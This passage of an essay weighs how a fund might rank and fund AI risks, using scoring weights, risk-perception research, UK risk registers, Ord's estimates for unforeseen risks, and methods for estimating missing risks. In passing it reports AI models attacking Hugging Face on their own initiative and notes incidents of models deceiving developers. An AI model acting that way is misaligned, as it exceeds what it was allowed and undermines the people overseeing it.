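Institutions have no official value, but economists can estimate part of one. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. This estimate covers only income, so it leaves out the reasons someone would rather live in a free country than an equally rich dictatorship.

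### Scores and weights

Multi-criteria scoring lets people compare unlike harms without converting them all into money. An analyst scores each risk from 0 to 100 on each kind of harm, gives each kind a weight so that the weights add up to 1, then multiplies and adds:

total = (weight on deaths × score for deaths) + (weight on institutions × score for institutions)

In an invented example, 100 on the deaths scale means a million deaths, and 100 on the institutions scale means that a country of 50 million people loses free elections and independent courts for 20 years. A weapons attack scores 80 on deaths and 20 on institutions, while social disruption scores 10 and 70. If deaths have weight w and institutions have weight 1 − w, the attack's total is 20 + 60w and disruption's is 70 − 60w.

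| Weight on deaths | Weapons attack | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 62 | 28 |

The order reverses when the weight on deaths passes 50 ÷ 120, or about 0.42. Board members who set the weight at 0.5 and 0.7 would both rank the attack first, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about values. Members who set it at 0.4 and 0.5 do need to settle it, because they would rank the risks differently.

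These totals measure the harm each event would cause if it happened, so the fund must still multiply each total by the event's probability. With a weight of 0.5, the attack has the higher expected harm only if it is more than 80% as likely as the disruption (40 ÷ 50).

A weight of 0.42 means little to most people, but it can be restated in terms of deaths. The attack kills 700,000 more people than the disruption, while the disruption scores higher on institutional damage by half the length of the scale. The two are equally bad if half the scale is as bad as 700,000 deaths, which makes the full scale as bad as 1.4 million. The board is therefore deciding whether 20 years without free elections or independent courts, in a country of 50 million, would be worse than 1.4 million deaths. Anyone who refuses to compare lives with institutions will object to that question as much as to a price in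 dollars, and they would be right that using weights doesn't avoid the comparison.

### How to ask for a weight

In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney says it is a mistake to weight harms by asking people how important each kind is, because the answer depends on how much of each harm is at stake. Almost everyone thinks lives are more important than money, but few would spend $100 billion to prevent one death.

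Suppose the board says that deaths are twice as important as institutions, which gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The attack then scores 60 overall and disruption scores 30. Suppose an analyst then extends the deaths scale to 10 million to include a worse pandemic. The attack's score for deaths falls from 80 to 8, and disruption's falls from 10 to 1. If the board keeps its weights, the attack's total is 12 and disruption's is 24, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's views have changed.

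The board should have changed its weights when the scale changed. The full scale of deaths now represents ten times as many people, so it should count 20 times as much as the full scale of institutional damage, not twice as much. With those weights, the attack again scores twice as much as disruption. But people seldom make this correction unprompted. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports an experiment in which most people adjusted their judgements of importance too little or not at all when the ranges changed.

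Swing weighting avoids the problem by including the ranges in the question. Each board member imagines a world with both harms at the top of their scales and chooses which one to remove first. If they choose the million deaths, removing those deaths gets 100 points. They then say how many points removing the institutional damage is worth by comparison. If they say 60, the weights are 100 ÷ 160 = 0.625 for deaths and 60 ÷ 160 = 0.375 for institutional damage.

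David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips used this method to compare drugs in *Drug Harms in the UK* (2010). A panel scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, including deaths, crime and family breakdown. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Heroin and crack both scored higher than alcohol for harm to users, but alcohol came first overall because of its harm to others. Someone who cares mainly about users could accept all the panel's scores and still rank heroin above alcohol.

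Adding up the scores assumes that how bad one kind of harm is doesn't depend on the others. This is doubtful here because institutions also keep people alive. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a major famine. If board members weight institutions heavily because they expect institutional failures to cause deaths, and the analyst has already counted those deaths on the other scale, the total includes them twice. The board would first have to decide whether it is weighting institutions for their own sake.

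### Four lists instead of one

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to oil spills, in a report called *Unfinished Business*. About 75 of the agency's senior managers and experts spent nine months on it. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature and damage to things like buildings and scenery, but did not combine the four rankings. No problem came near the top of all four or near the bottom of all four, so a single ranking would have depended on how the staff weighed damage to a forest against a case of cancer.

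The separate lists were still useful. Some problems, such as damage to the ozone layer, ranked high on several lists, which makes them priorities under a wide range of weights. The lists also showed that the agency was putting a great deal of effort into hazardous waste sites, which its staff considered a medium or low risk, and little into radon or indoor air pollution, which they considered a high one.

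The Delphi study could have used the same approach. Separate ratings for deaths, money and democratic norms would have let a fund apply its own weights, but would have made the questionnaire much longer.

### Is public dread a mistake?

The EPA's staff noticed that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own estimates of risk. Whether this was a failure depends on why the public and the staff disagreed.

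In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of research on how people judge risks. In one study, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, as did a group of students. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first. The professionals' judgements followed annual deaths fairly closely.

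Laypeople's concern depended more on two other qualities. The more important was dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Both would affect a public ranking of AI risks. An engineered pandemic would probably score very high on dread. Gradual disempowerment is unfamiliar in almost every respect, but it has no frightening event for people to picture.

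Good evidence shows that dread can distort how people judge risks. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked what people would pay to avoid a painful shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance, so the probability hardly mattered. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein calls this insensitivity to probability in the shock case "probability neglect", and it can be deadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result.

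Ignorance of the death figures doesn't fully explain people's rankings, though. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), an earlier report on the nuclear power study, describes how participants also estimated deaths in a typical year. The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 items but ranked it the riskiest. Many of them expected a disastrous year to be far worse than a typical one. They may have misjudged how bad it would be, but a rare disaster can account for most of the expected harm.

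Some parts of dread also look like values. Many people think a death from a danger imposed on someone is worse than a death from one they chose, such as skiing. An annual death count treats the two as equal. Slovic concluded that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions", and thought expert assessments typically left out legitimate concerns.

A fund can partly separate concern based on misjudged probability from concern about unfairness by giving people the facts and seeing whether their concern changes. If people worry less once they learn the probability, their concern came at least partly from misjudging it. Concern that persists because the risk is unfair should count, and the fund can give fairness its own scale and weight. It should then leave dread out of the scoring, because including it would count the unfairness twice.

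### What informed groups agree on

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure developed at Carnegie Mellon University in which people get the facts about risks before ranking them. Experts define the risks and write a short summary sheet for each one, using the same headings. Besides expected deaths and injuries, the headings include the most deaths possible in a single event, how long the harm takes to appear, how well scientists understand it and how much control people have over it. The sheets therefore cover most of Slovic's qualities, and participants can give them as much weight as they like.

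Participants read the sheets and then rank the risks by judgement. They also weight the headings, and the researchers calculate a second ranking from those weights. When the two rankings differ, a participant can consider whether to change the weights or the judgement. Small groups then discuss the risks and agree on a ranking, and each member privately revises their own.

The researchers intended the method for groups of ordinary citizens, but their main published test involved 218 professional risk managers, who ranked the dangers to pupils at an invented school, from bus crashes to lightning. The two kinds of ranking matched fairly well, and participants were satisfied with the discussions and the results. Different people and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which headings mattered most.

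That last result is encouraging for a fund whose board can't agree on weights, but it may not carry over to AI. People with different weights will produce similar rankings if the same few risks are bad in most respects. In the example of the attack and the disruption, each risk is much worse than the other on one scale, which is when weights matter most. Agreement in the school study was lower for one set of risks, which the researchers called high-variance. All the school's risks threatened the same thing, its pupils' health, so nobody had to weigh a death against the loss of a court. Willis, DeKay and colleagues later extended the method to ecological damage, which is a step towards comparing deaths with other kinds of harm.

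The summary sheets would also be harder to write for social disruption. An expert can look up how many children lightning kills, but most of the entries for gradual disempowerment would be ranges or disputed guesses. Whoever wrote the sheet could sway the group by choosing which guesses to include.

### Britain's two lists

The British government assesses sudden risks separately from gradual ones. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events such as floods and terrorist attacks that require an emergency response. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess 95 of these risks, including eight linked scenarios. For each one, they describe a reasonable worst case, estimate how likely it is, and rate its impact from 1 to 5. A future pandemic, for example, has the highest impact rating and a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years.

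The impact rating covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and security. The most severe harm largely determines the overall rating, so officials don't need to assign a weight to each kind. The drawback is that the rating may barely reflect how many kinds of harm a risk causes. If only the highest score mattered, a risk that scored 5 for the economy and 1 for everything else would outrank a risk that scored 4 on all seven.

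This approach still needs an exchange rate between deaths and money, because a score of 3 has to be about equally bad for every kind of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" cyberattack on data centres could cause up to 200 deaths and cost hundreds of millions of pounds. If those upper limits are equally bad, a death is worth between £500,000 and £5 million. Even the low end is well above the $100,000 implied by the top level of the Delphi scale.

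The British system classes AI mainly as a chronic risk, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register first listed it as one in 2023, according to CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a "chronic risk" to its national security*. Since July 2025, the UK government has assessed chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The analysis describes 26 risks but does not score or rank them, because officials consider probabilistic assessments less effective for systemic, enduring problems.

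The entry on AI covers much of social disruption. According to the entry, job losses could reduce income tax receipts, and AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust, especially among people who have lost work. Disinformation and the dominance of large technology companies also have separate entries. Cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are in the acute register and receive scores. The two lists therefore divide AI risks in nearly the same way as company safety frameworks do, although the British government at least examines both groups.

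Loss of control doesn't clearly belong on either list. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including it and referred to the assessment of chronic risks. Jarvis added that the science department keeps a separate register of AI risks, which covers the economy and society as well as security.

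A slow harm can move into the register of acute risks if officials can tie it to an event. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced in July 2026 that this risk had been added, along with six others. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the new entry lists a worsening online information space among the forms that interference could take. That worsening is gradual, but it can be tied to the date of an election.

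Keeping two lists makes sense for emergency planners, because they need to know how many pumps and hospital beds to have ready, and neither helps with a loss of trust. Officials must also show how chronic risks such as AI could make each acute risk worse, which partly captures the combined harm that Kasirzadeh describes. But ministers still have to divide one budget between the two lists, and the lists don't include a way to do that. Only the acute risks have scores, so ministers can more easily find a number to justify spending on those.

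### Sorting risks by how to handle them

In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn go further than the British government by sorting risks into six types instead of a single list. They name the types after figures in Greek myth and recommend a different way of handling each.

| Type | What defines it | Example | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Enormous harm, very low probability | Nuclear power plants | Reduce the risk using scientific estimates |
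| Cyclops | Known harm, uncertain probability | Earthquakes | Reduce the risk using scientific estimates |
| Pythia | Uncertain harm and uncertain probability | Sudden changes in the climate system | Precaution |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting harm that may be irreversible, with weak evidence of its cause | Long-lived chemical pollutants | Precaution |
| Cassandra | Likely and severe harm, but after a long delay | Gradual climate change | Public discussion |
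| Medusa | Little harm by experts' estimates, but great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion |

The main advantage of this scheme is that a poorly understood risk gets a different response instead of a lower rank. A biological attack resembles the Cyclops, because its possible harm is better known than its probability. Klinke and Renn would try to estimate the probability more precisely and prepare for the harm. Gradual disempowerment is closer to Pandora's box, because it would be widespread and possibly irreversible, and the evidence for it is thin. They would contain it early and look for safer substitutes, which for AI might mean keeping people in charge of some decisions even when a machine is cheaper.

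Assigning a risk to a class can be as contentious as ranking it, however. Kulveit and colleagues might see gradual disempowerment as a Cassandra, a danger that people ignore because it is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor might see it as a Medusa, a danger that causes more alarm than it warrants. Klinke and Renn would recommend public discussion in both cases, either to make people take a Cassandra more seriously or to calm them down about a Medusa.

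A fund also can't use the types to decide how to divide $10 million. It could learn from them that work on biological weapons should include better estimates of probability, and that work on disempowerment should favour steps that keep options open. But if it then gave each applicant $5 million, it would still be judging how bad deaths are compared with damage to institutions, without having discussed it.

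## What weight should go to risks that nobody has identified?

Whether the fund uses probabilities, worst cases or weighted scores, it can rank only the risks on its list. If it divides its whole $10 million among the listed risks, it gives unforeseen risks a weight of zero. That would be reasonable if no grant could reduce unforeseen risks, but few boards would say they had chosen to do this.

### Ord's one in thirty

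One of the few people to put a number on unforeseen risks is Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance that each of several threats would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, reproduces the full table. These are the largest entries:

| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
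| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

Toby Ord puts the total existential risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from dangers that nobody has identified at 1 in 30, so unforeseen risks account for roughly a fifth of the total. By his estimates, they are as dangerous as engineered pandemics and about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His separate estimate for "other" risks covers ones that have already been identified, including nanotechnology, permanent dystopia and microbes brought back from other planets, as Aird (2020) explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

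Ord defended these figures in an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He said his total of 1 in 6 allows for people recognising the dangers and reducing them. If people mostly went on ignoring the dangers, his estimate would be 1 in 3.

His main reason for not choosing a lower figure for unforeseen risks is that people discovered most of the known ones recently. Scientists asked in 1930 to list the threats of the next hundred years would have missed nuclear weapons, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. They would also have missed engineered pandemics and AI. Dickens points out that even after 1945, it took almost 40 years for anyone to realise that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter.

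Ord can say much more about unforeseen natural risks than about unforeseen technological ones, because humans have survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The true risk must therefore be far lower, and that includes the risk from natural dangers nobody has thought of. We have no such record for new technology. Language models have been in wide use for only a few years, so our survival so far shows very little about what they might eventually do.

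Ord said he found it harder to explain why his figure isn't higher. Koehler suggested that a century may be too short for many new dangers to appear, and Ord thought that could be right. He also expects people to get better at managing all risks, including new ones. Wiblin suggested that the named risks already cover computing, biology and physics, which leaves little room for anything else. Stefan Schubert made a similar point in reply to Dickens, but added that the broad categories could still contain unknown dangers, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. The size of the unforeseen category therefore depends partly on how broadly someone defines the others.

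### Is a number like this any use?

Dickens found only one other estimate. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1% over the next century, about a thirty-third of Ord's figure. Their ranking of the risks is closer to Ord's. They rated unknown consequences as ten times more likely than anything else they scored, with the possible exception of AI, which they put between 0% and 10%. This agreement is weak evidence, however, because Armstrong and Ord worked at the same Oxford institute.

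Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thinks this understates the uncertainty, and the gap between 0.1% and 3.3% supports his view. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts even for AI, a threat that people can at least describe. Nobody can count the deaths from an unforeseen risk. Even for AI, the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, counting the deaths so far would reveal little about extinction, because the worry is about future technology.

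Critics also have nothing to examine when a risk is unforeseen. They can dispute a step in the argument behind Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, but can only say that his 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks feels too high. Fodor (2020), for example, critically reviewed Ord's estimates but concentrated on AI and engineered pandemics.

Dickens suspects that unforeseen risks may be even more dangerous than Ord thinks. In Ord's table, natural threats are the least likely, twentieth-century technologies are worse, and future technologies are the worst. If this trend continues, the next threats discovered will be worse still. Dickens also suggests that recently discovered threats may look bad because nobody has had time to rule them out. He doesn't find this convincing, though he is no more than 50% confident in his own argument.

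Koehler and Wiblin put a related problem to Ord. If uncertainty is a reason to worry more, then people should worry most about whatever they know least about, without limit. Ord accepted that a threat needs some positive argument behind it, as he thinks AI has. For unforeseen risks, the only such argument is the rate at which people have found new risks. That rate justifies a weight above zero, but it isn't enough to determine whether the weight should be 3% or 0.1%.

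The fund can't adopt Ord's figure of 1 in 30 unchanged, because it covers risks from all human activity, not just AI, and includes only harms from which humanity could never recover. Most of the harms the fund might prevent, such as a new kind of fraud or addiction, are much smaller and wouldn't count.

### Amodei's catch-all

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses unforeseen risks from AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He sorts the dangers of AI into five groups. The first four are AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to destroy things, dictators or companies that use it to seize power, and economic disruption. The fifth is indirect effects, and he calls his discussion of them "a catchall for unknown unknowns".

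Amodei asks the reader to suppose that people have dealt with the first four groups of risks and that AI has compressed a century of progress into a decade. He gives three examples of what could then go wrong. Biologists might learn to increase human intelligence but make people less stable. AI might change daily life in unhealthy ways, for instance by founding a religion with millions of converts or by telling people what to do and say at every moment. People might also lose their sense of purpose.

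Because Amodei has named these examples, they are now poorly understood risks rather than unidentified ones, and the fund could put them on its list today. He says nobody could make an exhaustive list of unknown unknowns, and he gives no probability for them. He mentions "AI psychosis" (delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot), suicides, and romantic relationships with AI as early hints of unhealthy change, but he gives no data on how common they are.

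Kahn recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but its remedies for indirect effects are the least developed. Amodei makes five suggestions for dealing with job losses, from better data to higher taxes. For indirect effects, he mentions improving the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, so that they serve people's long-term interests. He also hopes that trustworthy AI will help anticipate and prevent new problems. AI might well notice dangers that people miss, but this plan works only if people have already made powerful AI trustworthy, and failing to do that is the first danger on his list.

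### Comparing two lists

Statisticians can estimate how many items are missing from a list without knowing what those items are. Ecologists developed the method to count wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

Two independent lists of risks can take the place of the two catches. Suppose list A has 20 risks, list B has 15, and 10 appear on both. B contains 10 of A's 20 risks, or half of them. If A's risks are typical of all risks, B should contain half of those too. B has 15, so there should be 30 in total. The formula is:

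estimated total = (risks on A × risks on B) ÷ risks on both = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

The two lists name 25 different risks between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 are on neither.

Researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, on other kinds of list. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) used it to judge how complete searches of the medical literature were. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) explains how to use it to estimate how many killings are missing from every record.

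The closest precedent to a list of AI risks comes from military engineering. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazards listed by two firms competing to supply the same equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Halfway through, the firms had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. This overlap implies a total of 67.5 hazards, of which the two firms together had found 56. Each firm had missed a hazard that seems obvious in hindsight. One had not listed excessive vibration, and the other had not listed poor ventilation. By the end, they had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, and the formula implied that only about one was missing from both lists.

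Someone also has to decide which items match, and this was sometimes difficult even for equipment. One firm listed a stressful workplace, inadequate training and inadequate manuals where the other had written "human error". AI risks are harder to match, because one author may call "disinformation" what another calls "loss of consensus reality". In the example of lists A and B, an analyst who found 12 matches instead of 10 would estimate that 2 risks were missing, while one who found 8 would estimate 10 or 11.

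### Good and Turing's estimate

Another method needs only one set of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea that Alan Turing had during their wartime work on codebreaking. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

Suppose a regulator has 100 reports of harm from AI, and 6 of them each describe a kind of harm found in no other report. The chance that the next report describes a new kind of harm is then about 6%. This is because a report picked at random from the 100 has a 6% chance of describing a kind of harm not found in the other 99, and the next report should be about as likely to be new.

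Applying this method to the AI Risk Repository gives zero, because no kind of risk appears in it only once. Even the rarest, AI welfare, appears in two frameworks. But this result mainly reflects the Repository's broad categories, which leave few chances for a new kind to appear.

### Copied lists look complete

Both methods go wrong when the observations aren't independent. If all 15 risks on list B had been copied from list A, the formula would give a total of 20, all of them already on A. No risks would seem to be missing, however many both lists had left out. Good and Turing's estimate goes wrong in the same way if a second newspaper repeats each of the regulator's 100 reports. No kind would appear only once among the 200 reports, so the estimated chance that the next report is of a new kind would fall from 6% to zero.

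People who write AI risk lists read one another's work, and some copy deliberately. For example, OpenAI adopted the EU Code's four specified risks, so comparing the two lists would show a perfect match but reveal nothing about what they omit.

Lists can also overlap too much without any copying, because some items are easier to notice. HRDAG warns that records of killings favour well-known victims who died in daylight, in cities, in front of witnesses, so some victims appear on several lists and others on none. Dramatic AI risks such as engineered pandemics are probably also easier to notice than slow ones. The two defence firms followed the same safety standard and used similar techniques, so they could have missed the same hazards. Their final estimate of one missing hazard may therefore be too low.

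The opposite error is also possible. If one list covers weapons and the other covers employment, they might share only one risk, and the formula would give a total of 300 risks.

Even two independent lists can reveal only risks that somebody could have identified at the time. In 1930, two groups of scientists working separately might have produced almost identical lists, neither of which included nuclear weapons. Dickens distinguishes risks that are possible today but overlooked from those that will become possible only with future technology. Capture-recapture can help with the first kind but not the second.

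Ord describes how astronomers estimate the number of undiscovered asteroids from how quickly new discoveries tail off. They think about 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across pass near the Earth, and that they have found about 95% of them. He suggested plotting the discovery of existential risks in the same way, and saw no particular sign that people were running out of new ones. The estimate is easier for asteroids, because their number doesn't grow.

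None of these methods shows how bad the missing risks are. The five that lists A and B missed might be trivial, or one of them might be worse than the other 29 combined. The fund could assume that they are as bad as the average named risk, but that average depends mostly on a few extreme cases. Caseley and colleagues found that severity is hard to judge even for identified hazards. The two firms gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, their ratings differed by three levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Much of the disagreement had a good explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials, but nobody can look for such explanations for a hazard that is on neither list.

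### How well did earlier lists do?

We can also judge how much today's lists leave out by checking older ones. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which described how people might misuse AI over roughly the next five years. By 2026 there was plenty of evidence to check it against.

| Harm documented in 2025 or 2026 | What the 2018 report expected | How well it was foreseen |
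|---|---|---|
| Hackers, probably working for China, used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations and left most of the work to it | AI that automates much of the work of hacking | In kind and form |
| An impostor imitated the voice of the US secretary of state in messages to foreign ministers | Convincing fake voices used to deceive people | In kind and form |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women and children in huge numbers | Fake video and audio, with politicians as the main example | In kind, but not in form |
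| People became delusional or suicidal during long relationships with chatbots | Nothing, since nobody was misusing the AI | Not foreseen |

The 2018 report did well on its own subject, though it included some things that haven't happened, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. Its largest omissions come from the choice to cover only deliberate misuse. That choice also excluded AI systems that do harm on their own initiative, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

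A later list came closer to predicting the harms of chatbots. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, described 21 risks from language models. One was that people would treat a chatbot as human, then trust it too much or confide in it unwisely. The list identified the right kind of harm but gave little idea of its scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide in a given week. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a harmful chatbot could reach, but not that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many of them would have been suicidal anyway.

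Some specialists had been more precise. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that even brief contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in ordinary people. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, about two years before such cases became widely known. So the danger Amodei presented as a hint of unknown ones was already familiar to people who had read Østergaard. It was missing from many general lists of AI risks because the people who wrote them mostly came from other fields.

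This test is small, because it uses only two lists and a few well-known harms, and lenient, because a broadly worded prediction will match almost anything that happens later. It also can't include harms that nobody has noticed yet. But it suggests that over five or ten years, most new harms from AI will be of a kind somebody has already described, though perhaps at an unexpected scale. Ord's example of the scientists of 1930, by contrast, covers a century in which whole new sciences appeared. A fund that plans a few years ahead could therefore give unforeseen risks much less weight than one that plans for the century, and might gain more from asking psychiatrists, teachers and fraud investigators what is missing from its list.

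### Finding new risks earlier

In horizon scanning, a group of experts from different fields collects early signs of possible problems, scores them for novelty and importance, and picks the few that deserve attention. OpenAI planned something similar in its "unknown unknowns" workstream, which it later dropped.

Conservation biologists have tested how well horizon scanning works. In 2009 a group led by William Sutherland of Cambridge University chose 15 emerging issues that could affect wildlife. Ten years later, the group judged that five of the issues, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat, had become widely important. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three hadn't emerged at all. This is a good record for such an uncertain task, although some of the people who chose the issues also judged the results. The review also covered only the 15 chosen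 issues. To find out what the scan missed, someone would have to start from the problems of 2019 and check how many were on the list.

Scanning for unknown risks can create new ones. Pamlin and Armstrong's suggestions for unknown risks, which Dickens quotes, include "smart sensors and surveillance" to detect trouble early. A government that watched its citizens closely enough to catch every new danger would be partway to the concentration of power that other people on the fund's list are trying to prevent.

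Incident reporting starts from harms and near misses that have already happened. Aviation shows how useful it can be. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and almost hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and their jet hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from crews at every American airline, so that crews can learn from one another's near misses.

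The public AI Incident Database has collected reports since 2020, mostly from the news. In 2023 it listed the suicide of a Belgian man who had confided in a chatbot. American regulators didn't demand information from the makers of companion chatbots until more than two years later. News reports had already identified the risk, but a single case didn't persuade the regulators to act on it.

Most incidents never reach a database. In medicine, where reporting systems are decades old, a 2006 review of 37 studies found that doctors and patients typically failed to report about 94% of the side effects of drugs. News reports also over-represent the kinds of visible victim that HRDAG describes. Accumulative risks may never produce an incident, because a gradual harm, such as a country's courts slowly becoming less independent, has no single event to report.

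The design of the form also affects whether people can report something new. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these as injury or death caused by a stolen or altered model or by loss of control of a model, models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably fit none of these categories. Regulators could cheaply add an open question about any other serious harm, but they would also need staff with time to read the answers.

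## Should the next resources go to study, to known risks or to resilience?

Even a fund that had ranked every risk correctly wouldn't know which grant to make, because a ranking compares all the harm each risk could do, and a grant removes only a little of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm is 1,000 units from weapons and cyberattacks and 300 from social disruption. If $10 million would remove 0.5% of the first or 4% of the second, it would prevent 5 units or 12, so the fund should spend it on social disruption, even though that is the smaller risk.

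The fund could also spend its money in two ways that neither applicant has proposed. It could pay for research on social disruption before deciding, or improve resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever the cause.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many charities compare problems by asking how large they are, how little other people are doing about them and how easy it is to make progress. The American grant-maker Coefficient Giving devised this framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a product that this careers-advice nonprofit uses to rank problems:

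good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, writes out the factors as ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The percentages cancel when we multiply the three ratios, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

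Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on a known risk and $20 million on social disruption, and the two problems are equally large. An extra $10 million would increase the first budget by 1% or the second by 50%. If each 1% increase solves 0.1% of the known risk but 0.01% of social disruption, the $10 million would solve 0.1% of the known risk or 0.5% of social disruption. It would do five times as much good if spent on social disruption, which is a tenth as tractable but 50 times as neglected.

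The 0.01% estimate of tractability is the weak point. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, whereas people can often measure the size of a problem and the money going into it. If doubling the work on disruption might solve anything from 0.01% to 10% of it, the grant could do anywhere from a twentieth to 50 times as much good as work on the known risk. Tractability is usually least certain for the least understood risks, since it's hard to know where to interrupt a harm without knowing how it comes about. A fund that simply picks the highest product will then run into the optimizer's curse again.

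The result also depends on how broadly the fund defines each problem. Narrow problems such as malaria tend to score better than broad ones such as global health, because someone has already picked out a promising part of the broader problem. "Biological weapons" is fairly narrow, but "social disruption" covers issues as different as junior hiring and the independence of courts. A fairer comparison would use one specific project on disruption.

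Neglectedness has a similar problem. Few people work specifically on AI-driven unemployment, but labour ministries already spend large sums helping people who lose their jobs. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, which puts even more weight on the least certain factor. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring a problem for bad reasons, since they may have looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

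### High priority, but not for everyone

80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016, at first mainly because AI systems might pursue goals of their own. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, although the organisation didn't know how likely or severe they were. It thought that working on power grabs might do even more good than working on AI takeover, because so few people were doing it, but that the problem might look less pressing after more study.

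80,000 Hours ranked concentration of power second on its March 2026 list, behind power-seeking AI and ahead of pandemics. In July, its website's menu listed extreme power concentration under "core problems", and gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds under "emerging priorities". These positions partly reflect the great weight 80,000 Hours gives to future generations, and not every fund will give them as much.

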